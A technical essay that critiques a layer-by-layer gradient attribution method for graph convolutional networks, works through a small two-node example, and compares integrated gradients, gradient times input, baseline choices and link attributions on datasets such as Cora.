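The two-node network has two layers and no separate predictor, so we can use its logits as R and multiply one factor per layer. Every column of Â sums to 1 and both ReLUs are active, so each factor is the sum of a row of weights. The row sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 3 = 4 for W1, and 1 + 0 = 1 and −1 + 6 = 5 for W2. The layer-product scores at both nodes are therefore 1 × 1 = 1 for the first feature and 4 × 5 = 20 for the second.

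The closest exact counterpart to the layer-product score is the gradient of the sum of all four logits, since the score also sums over nodes and classes. Adding the exact gradients for classes A and B gives (−1.5, 8) for each target, so the total for both targets is (−3, 16). Here the layer-product score agrees with the gradient in ranking the second feature highest, but it gives the first feature the wrong sign.

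### Multiplying sums instead of summing products

Let T[a, k] be the derivative of the sum of all outputs with respect to the hidden value at node a, column k. The chain rule gives

Σ (∂H(1)[a, k]/∂X[i, j]) × T[a, k], summed over all a and k.

For a network with one hidden layer, the layer-product score is

(Σ ∂H(1)[a, k]/∂X[i, j]) × T[i, j].

The chain rule multiplies each derivative by the importance of the hidden value being differentiated, then adds the products. The layer-product score adds the derivatives first, then multiplies the total by the importance of the single hidden value in the same position as the input feature.

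We can see the effect by multiplying out the 20:

(1 + 3) × (−1 + 6) = 1 × (−1) + 1 × 6 + 3 × (−1) + 3 × 6.

The last two terms represent real paths, which enter and leave the second hidden column, and they add up to 15. The first two terms represent paths that enter the first hidden column but leave from the second. The network has no such paths, yet these terms add 5 to the score. The real paths through the first hidden column contribute 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the correct total is 16.

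For the first feature, the real paths contribute 2 through the first hidden column and −5 through the second, for a total of −3. The layer-product score keeps the 2 but multiplies the weight of −1 into the second hidden column by the importance of the first column instead of the second. This replaces the −5 with −1, so the total changes sign, from −3 to 1. In deeper networks, two negative factors can also produce a positive score even if no path connects them.

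The score can depend on a hidden unit that ReLU has closed, meaning its output is zero. If u's first feature rises from 1 to 4, the second hidden unit closes at both nodes. The first factor changes to (2, 1), because only the weights into the first hidden column now contribute. The second factor is still (1, 5), because the derivative of the next layer with respect to a hidden value does not depend on whether the ReLU that produced that value is open. The layer-product scores are therefore (2, 5), while the exact gradient of the summed logits is (2, 1). The score ranks the second feature first because it multiplies that feature's entry in the first factor by the summed outgoing weights of the closed unit.

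The same mistake distorts comparisons between nodes. With every ReLU open, each of the L convolutional layers contributes a factor that includes the sum of column i of Â, so the score includes this sum raised to the power L. The exact gradient instead includes the sum of column i of Â^L, as follows from Saber and Salehi-Abari's formula for networks without ReLU. In the earlier example of a survey with nine links and a paper linked only to the survey, assume that the other eight papers also have no further links. With three layers and Kipf and Welling's weights, the layer-product score for any given word is about 25 times as large at the survey as at the paper. For the exact gradient of all the outputs, the ratio is about 2.3.

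The layer-product score equals the gradient of the summed outputs if T is the same for every hidden value that the feature reaches. It is also exact if every weight matrix is diagonal and the node has no links, because then feature j of node i affects only the entry in the same position. A GCN is designed to mix features and nodes, so neither condition is likely to hold.

### Hidden column j is not feature j

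Equation 5 treats column j as the same feature in every layer. Kim and colleagues describe H(l)[i, j] as the jth feature of the ith node after l layers, which suggests that a word keeps its column as it moves through the network. But multiplying by W makes each hidden column a mixture of all the input features, and the order of the hidden columns is arbitrary.

In the two-node network, swapping the columns of W1 and the rows of W2 exchanges the two hidden units:

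| Matrix | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W1 after the swap | (−1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| W2 after the swap | (−1, 6) | (1, 0) |

The network still adds the same two terms, in the opposite order, so the logits and the exact gradient are unchanged for every input. The row sums of W1 are still 1 and 4, but those of W2 are now 5 and 1. The layer-product scores therefore change from (1, 20) to (5, 4), and the first feature now ranks above the second.

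Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the general principle implementation invariance. If two networks produce the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same scores. They point out that different random starting values can lead training to different weights for the same function, and that this should not change the explanation. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function.

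Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, two other methods that pass scores back through the layers, also violate the principle. But because both methods sum over all the units in a layer, their scores don't change when the units are reordered, a much easier requirement that the layer-product score fails to meet.

Reordering is one of two changes described in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) that leave the function of a ReLU network alone. The other is to multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number. If we divide the weights into the first hidden unit by 4 and multiply those out of it by 4, the layer-product scores become (−2, 16.25):

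| Network | Layer-product scores | Exact gradient of the summed logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 20) | (−3, 16) |
| Hidden units swapped | (5, 4) | (−3, 16) |
| First hidden unit rescaled | (−2, 16.25) | (−3, 16) |

The reordering problem makes part of every score random. Training usually starts from random weights and treats all the units in a hidden layer alike, so every order of the units is equally likely. Averaging the scores over both orders in the example gives (3, 12), which is the first factor, (1, 4), multiplied by 3. In deeper networks too, a node's scores averaged over all orders are proportional to the first factor, which measures how much each feature raises the total of the first hidden layer. The later factors multiply each feature's score by numbers from hidden units that have no particular connection to that feature.

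The reordering argument applies to Kim and colleagues' method because its formula has a separate weight matrix for each layer. The background section of their paper gives a different formula, in which all layers share a single matrix. The argument might not apply to that formula, because with shared weights one generally can't reorder the first hidden layer without also changing what the network does to the input. Even so, sharing the weights would not make the product of sums correct.

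### Every layer needs the same width

Equation 5 also requires each hidden layer to have as many columns as X, or some features would have no matching hidden column. In Kipf and Welling's network for Cora, which has 16 hidden columns, the score would be undefined for 1,417 of the 1,433 word features.

Kim and colleagues make every hidden matrix the same shape as X. For Cora, each layer then has 1,433² weights, or about 2.1 million, and their three layers have about 6.2 million in total. Kipf and Welling's whole network has 23,040 weights. Equal widths make the formula computable, but they don't connect a hidden column with the input feature of the same number. A network that adds each layer's input to its output would have some such connection, because a copy of feature j would stay in column j, but the layers in the paper don't do this.

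### No class in the formula

Kim and colleagues want to find the features that most influence a node's classification, but equation 3 sums the derivatives over all classes. A word that raises one logit by 5 and lowers another by 5 may be very useful for telling those two classes apart, yet its effects cancel in the sum.

The problem is worse if R contains probabilities, as the paper defines it. A node's probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises, the others fall by the same total. The sum in equation 3 is therefore exactly zero for every entry of H(L). That sum is a factor in equation 5, so every layer-product score is also zero. A program might still return tiny nonzero scores because of rounding errors, but ranking by them would be meaningless. Kim and colleagues probably differentiated something other than the probabilities, but they do not say what.

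Using logits avoids the exact zero, but the scores can then depend on weight values that don't affect the predictions. If the predictor is a single linear layer, the last factor for hidden column j is the sum of row j of its weight matrix. The derivative of the training loss shows that plain gradient descent never changes these row sums, so the last factor keeps its value from random initialisation. Subtracting 6 from both entries in the second row of W2, as before, leaves every probability unchanged but changes the layer-product scores from (1, 20) to (1, −28). An exact gradient summed over the classes would have the same weakness.

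A third possibility is that the program differentiated the logarithms of the probabilities, a common output format for classifiers in PyTorch. In the two-node network, the layer-product scores would then be about (0.99, −27.8). The second feature's score is therefore 20, zero or −27.8 depending on the form of the output, though the network's predictions are the same in all three cases.

### Sums and averages give the same ranking

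Kim and colleagues present the version with averages as an alternative to the version with sums. But the average of a matrix is its sum divided by the number of entries, and this number doesn't depend on i or j. With n nodes, d features, c classes and L convolutional layers, using averages divides every score by the same constant:

(n × d)^L × (n × c).

In the two-node network, each of the two factors is an average over four entries, so the scores are (1, 20) divided by 16, or (0.0625, 1.25). For the paper's synthetic graph, which has 75 nodes, 30 features, 3 classes and 3 layers, the constant is 2,250³ × 225, or about 2.6 trillion. For Cora it is about 10²⁴.

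Rounding errors aside, both versions must therefore rank the features of a trained network in the same order and select the same features in any test that removes the top N. Kim and colleagues still report slightly better results with averages on their synthetic data. The difference can't come from the formulas, but it might come from separate training runs or a different colour scale in the figures.

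### What the paper leaves open

The paper omits several details that affect the scores. For example, the readout layer turns H(L) into a single vector with n × d entries, but the paper does not explain how the predictor gets a class for each node from this vector. On Cora, a fully connected layer from the whole vector to all 18,956 outputs would need about 74 billion weights, so the predictor presumably handled each node separately. If it mixed the nodes, the last factor would include effects on the classes of other nodes.

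The predictor can also be any classification layer, and the paper doesn't specify which one the experiments used or whether a large negative score counts as a strong influence. In the two-node network with the first hidden unit rescaled, the first feature has a score of −2, so ranking by value puts it last even when the goal is to find features that matter in either direction. Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess both choices, as well as the form of the output.

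### Using the chain rule instead

The fix is to run the ordinary backward pass from the logit for one class c at one target node v, which weights each derivative by the score of the entry it leads to. This still works backward through the network layer by layer, as Kim and colleagues intended, but hidden columns no longer have to match input features, so the layers can have any width and the order of the hidden units doesn't matter.

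Choosing a target and a class is not enough. If we restrict equation 3 to v's class B logit, the last factor for v is 0 in the first hidden column and 3 in the second. Keeping the product in equation 5 then gives v scores of (1 × 0, 4 × 3) = (0, 12) instead of (−3, 9). Swapping the hidden units changes the scores to (1 × 3, 4 × 0) = (3, 0), so the feature that most strongly supports class B gets a score of zero.

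The correct version is also easier to program. In PyTorch, it takes three lines:

```
X.requires_grad_(True)
Z = model(X, A_hat)                            # logits
scores = torch.autograd.grad(Z[v, c], X)[0]    # same shape as X
```

It takes about as much computation as the layer-product score, which needs a separate backward pass through each layer and so performs nearly the same matrix multiplications.

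## What the experiments with layer-by-layer scores found

Kim and colleagues tested the layer-product score on a small artificial graph and on Cora. For each, they trained a network with three graph convolutional layers, using 65% of the nodes for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing. The learning rate was 0.01, and dropout set a random 10% of values to zero during training. On Cora this split gives about 1,760 labelled training papers, compared with 140 in Kipf and Welling's experiment.

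### The synthetic graph

The artificial graph has 75 nodes and 30 features, arranged in three blocks:

| Nodes | Features equal to 1 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–25 | 1–10 | A |
| 26–50 | 11–20 | B |
| 51–75 | 21–30 | C |

All other entries of X are 0, so every node in a class has the same features, and any one of a node's ten 1s is enough to identify its class. The paper does not specify which nodes are linked. The first layer would mix the blocks of different classes only if their nodes were linked.

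Kim and colleagues first drew X and the layer-product scores as heat maps, with darker colours for larger values. They report that the scores are high in the same three blocks where X is 1, and conclude that the method accurately finds the most influential features.

A copy of X would score perfectly on this test, because the planted features are the only nonzero ones. The result still provides a little evidence for the method, because the layer-product formula does not multiply by X, so the blocks must come from the trained weights and the pattern of active ReLUs. But the heat maps don't show whether the method finds the features the network uses or just those a node has.

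The test also assumes that the network uses all ten features in a block, though one per class would be enough. If a network relied only on feature 7 for class A, a faithful heat map would have one dark column there, and the test would count that as a failure. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, cite an earlier warning about this kind of mismatch between a pattern in the data and how the graph network uses it.

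### Zeroing the top feature

In the second, more informative test on the synthetic graph, Kim and colleagues set each node's highest-scoring features to 0, ran the trained network again and measured the test loss and accuracy. The top feature was the 7th for class A, the 18th for class B and the 24th for class C. Zeroing it raised the loss from 0.7742 to "1.0174 or 1.0812". Accuracy stayed at 1, even when they zeroed the top five features.

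The paper does not name its loss function. If it is cross-entropy, the usual choice, the loss is the average of −ln p over the test nodes, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A network that gave each of the three classes a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of ln 3, or about 1.099. Converting the reported losses back into probabilities gives:

| Input | Test loss | Typical probability of the correct class |
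| --- | --- | --- |
| All features | 0.7742 | 0.46 |
| Top feature zeroed, lower reported loss | 1.0174 | 0.36 |
| Top feature zeroed, higher reported loss | 1.0812 | 0.34 |
| Any (uniform guess) | 1.0986 | 0.33 |

Removing one of ten features left the network barely more confident than a uniform guess. It still classified every test node correctly because the correct class only has to score slightly higher than the other two. Kim and colleagues attribute the unchanged accuracy to the other planted features, which still identify the class. This explanation is reasonable, but the test set has only 15 nodes, and nodes of the same class differ only in their links.

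A probability of 0.46 is surprisingly low for such an easy task. The program may have applied softmax twice, which is an easy mistake in PyTorch because its cross-entropy function already includes softmax. The loss could then never fall below about 0.55, and the true probabilities would be higher than those in the table. A uniform guess would still have a loss of ln 3.

The size of the increase is the paper's best evidence for the method. If all ten planted features had equal effects and the network had no biases, zeroing one of them at every node would multiply every logit by 0.9. If the two wrong classes were also equally likely, the loss would rise only to about 0.80. The reported increase is about eight to ten times as large as the increase under these assumptions, which suggests that the top feature mattered far more than an average one. However, Kim and colleagues did not zero any of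 the other nine for comparison. If the network was so fragile that losing any planted feature had a similar effect, the increase does not support the ranking.

The two loss values are also hard to reconcile. They appear to come from the sum and average versions of the score, but both versions rank the features identically, so zeroing the top feature in the same trained network should give the same loss for both. Separately trained networks could explain the difference, although the paper gives only one starting loss. Dropout left on during testing could also explain it, since the loss would then vary from run to run. Or one of the values may come from the test with five features zeroed.

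The text also contradicts its own numbers. It describes the test loss as gradually decreasing when more features are set to 0, but a few sentences later it reports the increase from 0.7742. The stated aim was to see whether loss and accuracy get worse, so "decreases" is probably a slip for "increases".

### Zeroing words on Cora

On Cora, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with the top 15 and top 30 features of each paper. They report that both loss and accuracy gradually decrease. Loss usually rises when accuracy falls, so this may be the same mistake, but the text gives no numbers for either.

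They call the effect significant because they changed "only 15 or 30 features out of 1433", but the deletion may have been larger than that sounds. A Cora paper contains about 18 of the dictionary's words on average, and the other entries in its row are already 0. If the top features are words the paper contains, zeroing 15 of them removes most of an average paper's words, and zeroing 30 removes all of them. Because the procedure does this to every paper, the neighbours lose their words too. Accuracy would then fall however well the method ranked the words.

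If the ranking includes words that a node doesn't have, zeroing them at that node changes nothing. In the two-node network, the layer-product scores are (1, 20) at both nodes, so the second feature ranks first at u even though u doesn't have it. Setting it to 0 leaves u's row unchanged, so the whole effect of the deletion comes from v, where the feature is present.

The paper does not specify whether the ranking covered all 1,433 features or only the words present in each document. If it covered all the features, the drop in accuracy would be a modest success, since removing 30 features at random would delete only about 0.4 words from an average paper in the dataset. If it covered only the words present, accuracy could have dropped because nearly every word was deleted.

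### The lists of top words

Kim and colleagues also list the 25 most influential features for each of Cora's seven classes. The first five are:

| Class | Top five features | Rank of feature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 168, 0, 380, 723, 1208 | 2 |
| Neural networks | 619, 0, 724, 1170, 171 | 2 |
| Case-based reasoning | 130, 0, 750, 1163, 223 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38, 1178, 801, 96, 1322 | 14 |
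| Probabilistic methods | 19, 0, 1426, 1177, 1290 | 2 |
| Rule learning | 68, 0, 380, 723, 1208 | 2 |
| Genetic algorithms | 140, 0, 988, 1355, 126 | 2 |

The paper identifies features by number and doesn't list the words they stand for, so readers can't check, for example, whether the top features for reinforcement learning include "reinforcement" and "learning", which most papers in that class contain.

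The lists of 25 features for theory and rule learning are identical except for the first entry, which is 168 for theory and 68 for rule learning. Two random lists of this length would share fewer than one feature on average, and no other pair of classes in the table shares more than five.

A copying mistake could have put one class's list in both rows. The first entries differ by a single digit, so the lists may be identical apart from a misprint. The paper also misprints Cora's 2,708 nodes as 2,078. A programming error could also have collected the same papers under two class names. Or the overlap could be real, because the layer-product score has no class term, so papers from different classes can get similar scores if they activate similar ReLUs. That would not easily explain why the order matches in 24 places, or why the other classes overlap so little. The paper does not give enough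 information to choose between these explanations.

Feature 0 ranks second in six of the seven classes. It may be a common and influential word, but the order of the lists suggests another possible explanation. After its first entry, the theory list consists of four runs of increasing feature numbers, with four, three, nine and eight entries. The first run goes from 0 to 1208, and the second starts at 252.

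Every class's list has at least one stretch of nine entries whose feature numbers increase. If the order were unrelated to the feature numbers, nine given entries would have a 1 in 362,880 chance of being in increasing order.

Tied scores would produce this pattern if the program listed tied features in order of feature number. Counts often tie, while sums or averages of derivatives rarely do, so the lists may rank features by something like the number of papers in which each one scored highly. The study does not explain how it combined scores for individual papers into a list for a class.

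Ties would favour feature 0, because it has the lowest number and so comes first in any tied group. If all of a paper's scores are equal, a program that picks the largest will often return feature 0 by default. This could happen if the program differentiated probabilities, since every layer-product score would then be zero apart from rounding errors. This doesn't prove that feature 0 is an artefact, but its rank is only weak evidence that the word matters.

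### The missing controls

Neither experiment compares the layer-product score with another way of choosing features. The most basic comparison would be random deletion, where for each node one zeroes the same number of features, chosen at random from those the node has, and repeats this many times. On the synthetic graph, one could also easily zero each of the ten planted features in turn and check whether the highest-scoring one causes the largest increase in loss.

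Agarwal and colleagues tested explanation methods for graph networks on nine real-world datasets. Random explanations matched and sometimes beat the published methods on faithfulness, and the gradient-based methods did poorly. The strongest random baseline selected links rather than features, so the result does not transfer directly to a ranking of words, but it does show why a drop in performance means little without comparing it with a random baseline.

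The second comparison is with the exact gradient of the predicted class's logit. There would be no reason to use the layer-product score if it were no better than the gradient at picking features to delete. Both methods would need to rank the same candidates, preferably only the features a node has, because otherwise one method could do better just by choosing fewer words the node lacks.

Adding noise features would fix the problem with the heat maps. For the synthetic graph, one could add 30 noise columns to X and, for each node, set ten of them at random to 1. A heat map that only copied X would then highlight 20 features per node, half of them noise. A method that responds to what the network uses should score the planted features higher than the noise.

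Researchers had already used this kind of control on Cora before 2023. In *GraphLIME* (2020), Huang, Yamada and colleagues added ten random features to each node and counted how many of them each explanation method selected, with random selection as one of the baselines. Cora has 1,433 real features, so a random list of 25 would contain a noise feature only about one time in six, and avoiding them is weak evidence that a method works. *GraphSVX* (2021) increased the number of features by 20% and explained 50 test nodes. On Cora this adds about 287 noise features, and a random list of 25 would contain about four.

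*GraphSVX* assumes that the network does not use the noise features. This assumption needs checking, since a network can fit random features that happen to match the labels of its training nodes. One can set only the noise features to zero and see whether the predictions change. If they do, an explanation that highlights some of the noise features may be correct.

Another control would test the layer-product formula by shuffling the units in each hidden layer of the trained network, along with their weights, and computing the scores again. The shuffle leaves the predictions unchanged. Repeating the zeroing test after each shuffle would show whether the reported increase in loss depends on a lucky ordering of the units. This requires no new training and would take minutes on a graph with 75 nodes. Retraining the network from several random starting points would show how much the results vary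 between training runs.

No one seems to have published a replication or later use of the method. The repository of Sookmyung Women's University, where Kim and colleagues did the work, lists no citations of the paper in Web of Science or Scopus.

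## Methods that turn gradients into contributions

A gradient entry gives the effect of a small change in a feature on the score, while a contribution is the feature's share of the score itself. For v's class B logit, the gradient is (−3, 9) at both nodes, so u has an entry of 9 for a feature it doesn't have. The four entries add up to 12, but the logit is 6. To divide the 6 among the features, a method has to use the feature values as well as the gradient.

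### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

score[i, j] = X[i, j] × ∂z/∂X[i, j].

In the two-node network, u's first feature gets 1 × (−3) = −3 and v's second feature gets 1 × 9 = 9. The absent features get zero, and the scores add up to the logit of 6.

In a linear formula, gradient times input is exactly what a feature adds to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that people regularly inspect this product to debug linear models. A ReLU network is also linear until some ReLU switches on or off, so gradient times input gives each feature's contribution to the linear formula that applies at this particular input. This can differ from the effect of deleting the feature. For v's second feature, gradient times input is 9, but deleting the feature lowers the logit by only 6 because the second hidden unit switches off before the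 feature reaches zero.

An absent feature always gets a score of zero, even if the network relies on its absence. The network might assign a Cora paper to the theory class partly because the paper lacks a word that is common in the other six areas, but that word could never appear in the explanation.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that multiplying the gradient by the input mitigates saturation, where important features have very small gradients. I don't see how it could, because multiplying a zero gradient by any input still gives zero. In the two-node network, both active features equal 1, so the scores for the class B probability stay tiny, at −0.018 and 0.041.

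### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the whole change. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input B to the actual input X. For a GCN, the score is

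IG[i, j] = (X[i, j] − B[i, j]) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂X[i, j] dt, with the derivative taken at B + t(X − B).

Along the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient of f is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full change in f.

The scores always sum to the output at X minus the output at B, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path from B to X at a rate equal to the sum of (X[i, j] − B[i, j]) × ∂z/∂X[i, j] over all features. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives both the difference in output and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal.

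For the logits of a GCN without biases, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline give the same scores as gradient times input.

1. Replacing X with tX, for any t > 0, multiplies the first layer's values before ReLU by t. Their signs stay the same, so the same ReLUs are open, and the layer's output is also multiplied by t.
2. The same argument applies to every later layer, so every ReLU in the network is in the same state at tX as at X.
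3. The backward pass uses only Â, the weights and the states of the ReLUs. The gradient is therefore the same at every point of the path except t = 0, and a single point doesn't affect an integral. Its average is the gradient at X, so the integrated gradient is X[i, j] × ∂z/∂X[i, j].

Completeness then explains why −3 and 9 add up to 6, since the logit at the baseline is zero.

The proof fails for probabilities because softmax is not linear. In the two-node network, the logits at tX are 0.5t and 6t, so the class B probability climbs from 0.5 to 0.996, with most of the rise early on the path. At X itself the curve is nearly flat. Integrated gradients include the steep part:

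| Output explained | Method | u's first feature | v's second feature | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class B logit | Either method | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| Class B probability | Gradient times input | −0.018 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Class B probability | Integrated gradients | −0.41 | 0.90 | 0.496 |

The last sum equals the rise from 0.5 to 0.996. With two classes, the two methods still give proportional scores. With more classes, they can rank the features differently because the probabilities of the competing classes change along the path.

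Sundararajan and colleagues also defend integrated gradients with axioms. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy their requirements, which include completeness and implementation invariance, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also allow averaging over several paths, which can give a different answer. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁. A method that switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders gives each feature 1/2. The score of zero for x₂ is easy to misread, because deleting either feature takes the output to zero.

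### Computing the integral

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the path:

```
total = 0
for k in range(m):
    t = (k + 0.5) / m
    Xt = (B + t * (X - B)).detach().requires_grad_(True)
    p = softmax(model(Xt, A_hat), dim=1)[v, c]
    total = total + torch.autograd.grad(p, Xt)[0]
scores = (X - B) * total / m
```

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum each time. Accuracy also depends on where in each interval the gradient is evaluated. Their formula uses the end of the interval, which with 20 steps gives a total of 0.462 for the class B probability, about 7% too low. The code above uses the midpoint, and its total is correct to four decimal places.

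The check can reveal problems in published examples. StellarGraph's *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN* is a tutorial that explains a GCN's prediction for one Cora paper, with an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. The output is a probability of 0.57, so the node scores should add up to less than 0.57. The largest single score is 10.03, and the target paper's own score is 3.61. Large negative scores elsewhere might cancel these, but the tutorial never adds up the scores. Deleting a paper's words can't change a probability by more than 1, so I suspect an error in the scaling. The tutorial also presents the ten links with the lowest scores as the most important, because it sorts the links from highest to lowest score and prints the last ten.

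Integrated gradients have also helped find mistakes in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a graph network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, because the architecture did not fully mix the features of atoms and atom pairs. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed identically.

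Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the features. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, tested this division on 14 graph networks whose weights they set by hand to detect particular fragments of molecules, so they knew which atoms each network used. Integrated gradients did best of the methods they tried. It ranked the fragment's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks when the final step was smooth, but for only one when the final step took a maximum. The researchers also built a network that detects its fragment reliably but for which integrated gradients spreads the scores across the molecule. In their networks, each message is a product of separate terms for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond. A GCN doesn't multiply two nodes' features together, so the failure rates may not carry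 over to GCNs.

For an ordinary GCN, the choice between integrated gradients and gradient times input may matter little. On Cora, *GRAFT* (2026) reports a fidelity of 0.775 for integrated gradients and 0.756 for gradient times input, from one random seed.

### Biases and features that stay fixed

The proof that the two methods agree assumes that the network has no biases. Suppose the second hidden unit in the two-node network has a bias of −0.5. Its value falls from 1 to 0.5, and the class B logit falls from 6 to 3. The unit is still active, so the gradient is unchanged and gradient times input still gives −3 and 9, which add up to twice the logit. But along the path from zero, the unit becomes active only at t = 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore halves the scores to −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to the logit.

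A bias in the last layer has a different effect, because neither method attributes it to any feature. If class B has an output bias of 2, its logit rises to 8, but its baseline logit is 2, so both methods divide only the difference of 6 among the features.

Scaling only the target node's features has much the same effect as adding a bias, because the neighbours' features then add a constant to each hidden unit. If u is fixed and v's second feature rises from 0 to 1, the second hidden unit becomes active when the feature reaches 1/3. The gradient is 9 for the remaining two thirds of the path, so the feature's score is 6 instead of 9. This score equals the effect of deleting the feature, as completeness requires when only one feature changes.

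Adding the two nodes' separate explanations doesn't give the logit. If only u's first feature is scaled, the second hidden unit stays active throughout and the feature's score is −3. The separate scores of 6 and −3 add up to 3, half the logit, because each calculation starts from a different baseline. A program that explains one node at a time therefore needs to report which rows of X it scaled.

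### Choosing a baseline

For word-presence features, zero is the obvious baseline because it means the word is absent. In a GCN without biases, setting all features to zero also makes every logit zero, so each of Cora's seven classes gets a probability of 1/7. Scores for a class probability therefore explain only its rise above 1/7. This baseline is a little strange to interpret, since it compares the paper with a version of Cora in which no paper has any words. The points along the path aren't real papers either, because their words are only partly present.

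Kipf and Welling divide each row of the feature matrix by its sum. If a program multiplies the original 0-or-1 entries by t before this division, t cancels. The network then gets the same input at every t > 0, and the scores add up to zero however confident the prediction is. To avoid this, the program has to multiply by t after the division.

Zero may have no special meaning for a continuous feature. *Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for cancer gene prediction* (Chatzianastasis, Vazirgiannis and Zhang, 2023) uses a zero baseline for a graph of genes. Some of the features are differences between tumour and healthy tissue, so zero means no difference, as long as later rescaling doesn't shift it. Zero would be a poor baseline for a feature such as age or temperature, where the dataset average is often more sensible.

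Changing the baseline also changes the question. In the two-node network, the average of each feature is 0.5. Starting both nodes from (0.5, 0.5) gives these scores for v's class B logit:

| Baseline | u's features | v's features | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | (−3, 0) | (0, 9) | 6 |
| Feature averages | (−1.5, −4.5) | (1.5, 4.5) | 0 |

The second row sums to zero because the logit is 6 at both ends of the path. Both rows are correct, but only the second gives scores to absent features, which is impossible with a zero baseline.

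The baseline can also be random. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, compares a zero baseline with noise that has the training data's mean and variance. The noise looks more like a real recording but has no structure in time. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) tried three baselines on Cora and two other citation datasets: zeros, uniform random values, and the input plus Gaussian noise. When they zeroed the features of the highest-scoring nodes, the predicted probability rose on average for the first two baselines, which suggests that the scores had picked the wrong nodes.

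Their third baseline did better but is hard to interpret. If B is X plus noise, then X − B is the noise with its sign reversed, so each score is roughly the gradient times a random number. On Cora, it still slightly beat Simpson and colleagues' new method. I think this is more a reason to doubt the test than to recommend the baseline.

Their new method replaces the straight line with a walk along the graph's links, from a distant node to the target. Because the features are numbers, a straight line between two feature matrices is well defined even in a discrete graph, contrary to what they argue, even if the points on it are unrealistic. The walk also moves between neighbours in large jumps, and a sum over a few jumps can be far from the integral. For example, suppose v starts with u's features and changes to its own in one step. The second hidden unit is inactive at the start, so the gradient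 there and every score are zero, although the class B logit rises from 0 to 6.

### Features and links

None of the scores so far apply to links. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that when links have no features of their own, explaining the input features gives the links no score, even though a link's existence is information. But links appear in the calculation as entries of Â, so we can differentiate with respect to those entries.

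Chatzianastasis and colleagues calculate the two sets of scores separately, using Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, for the features. First they scale the features from zero with the links fixed. Then they scale the link weights from zero with the features fixed. For a GCN, the second calculation is

IG[a, b] = Â[a, b] × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂Â[a, b] dt, with the derivative taken at X and tÂ.

Links behave differently from features because every layer reuses Â. In a network with L layers and no biases, replacing Â with tÂ multiplies the logit by t^L. Multiplying each gradient by its link weight therefore gives scores that add up to L times the logit, or 12 in the two-node network. Integrated gradients divides these scores by L, so they add up to the logit, which is 6.

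The 6 for links and the 6 for features are two ways of dividing the same logit, so adding them would count it twice. Scaling X and Â together by t avoids the double counting, but it makes the logit proportional to t^(L+1), so features always get 1/(L + 1) of the total and links get the rest. In the two-node network, that is 2 for features and 4 for links. The split depends only on the number of layers, so it isn't evidence that the network relies more on links than on words.

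There is also more than one way to remove a link. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) distinguishes between weakening a link before the weights in Â are calculated and weakening the message afterwards. In the first case the remaining weights adjust. In the two-node network, the difference is enough to reverse the sign of the link's score:

| How the link between u and v is removed | v's class B logit without it | Link's total score |
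| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Â is calculated | 18 | −12 |
| After Â is calculated | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the link before normalisation gives v's own features, which strongly favour class B, a weight of 1, whereas removing only the link's messages after normalisation leaves that weight at 1/2. PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks, applies the link mask of GNNExplainer (a method that learns which links to keep) after normalisation. The resulting scores therefore describe the messages a link carries and may not predict the effect of deleting the link from the graph.

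A link can also have a separate score in each layer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that, for linear networks, the gradient for a link in one layer gives the same score as removing the link from that layer alone. With ReLUs, the two scores are no longer exactly equal.

### SmoothGrad

A ReLU network's gradient can jump after a tiny change in the input. In the two-node network, the class B gradient for v's second feature is 0 when the feature is just below 1/3 and 9 when it is just above. SmoothGrad reduces this instability by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

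score[i, j] = average of ∂z/∂X[i, j] at X + noise.

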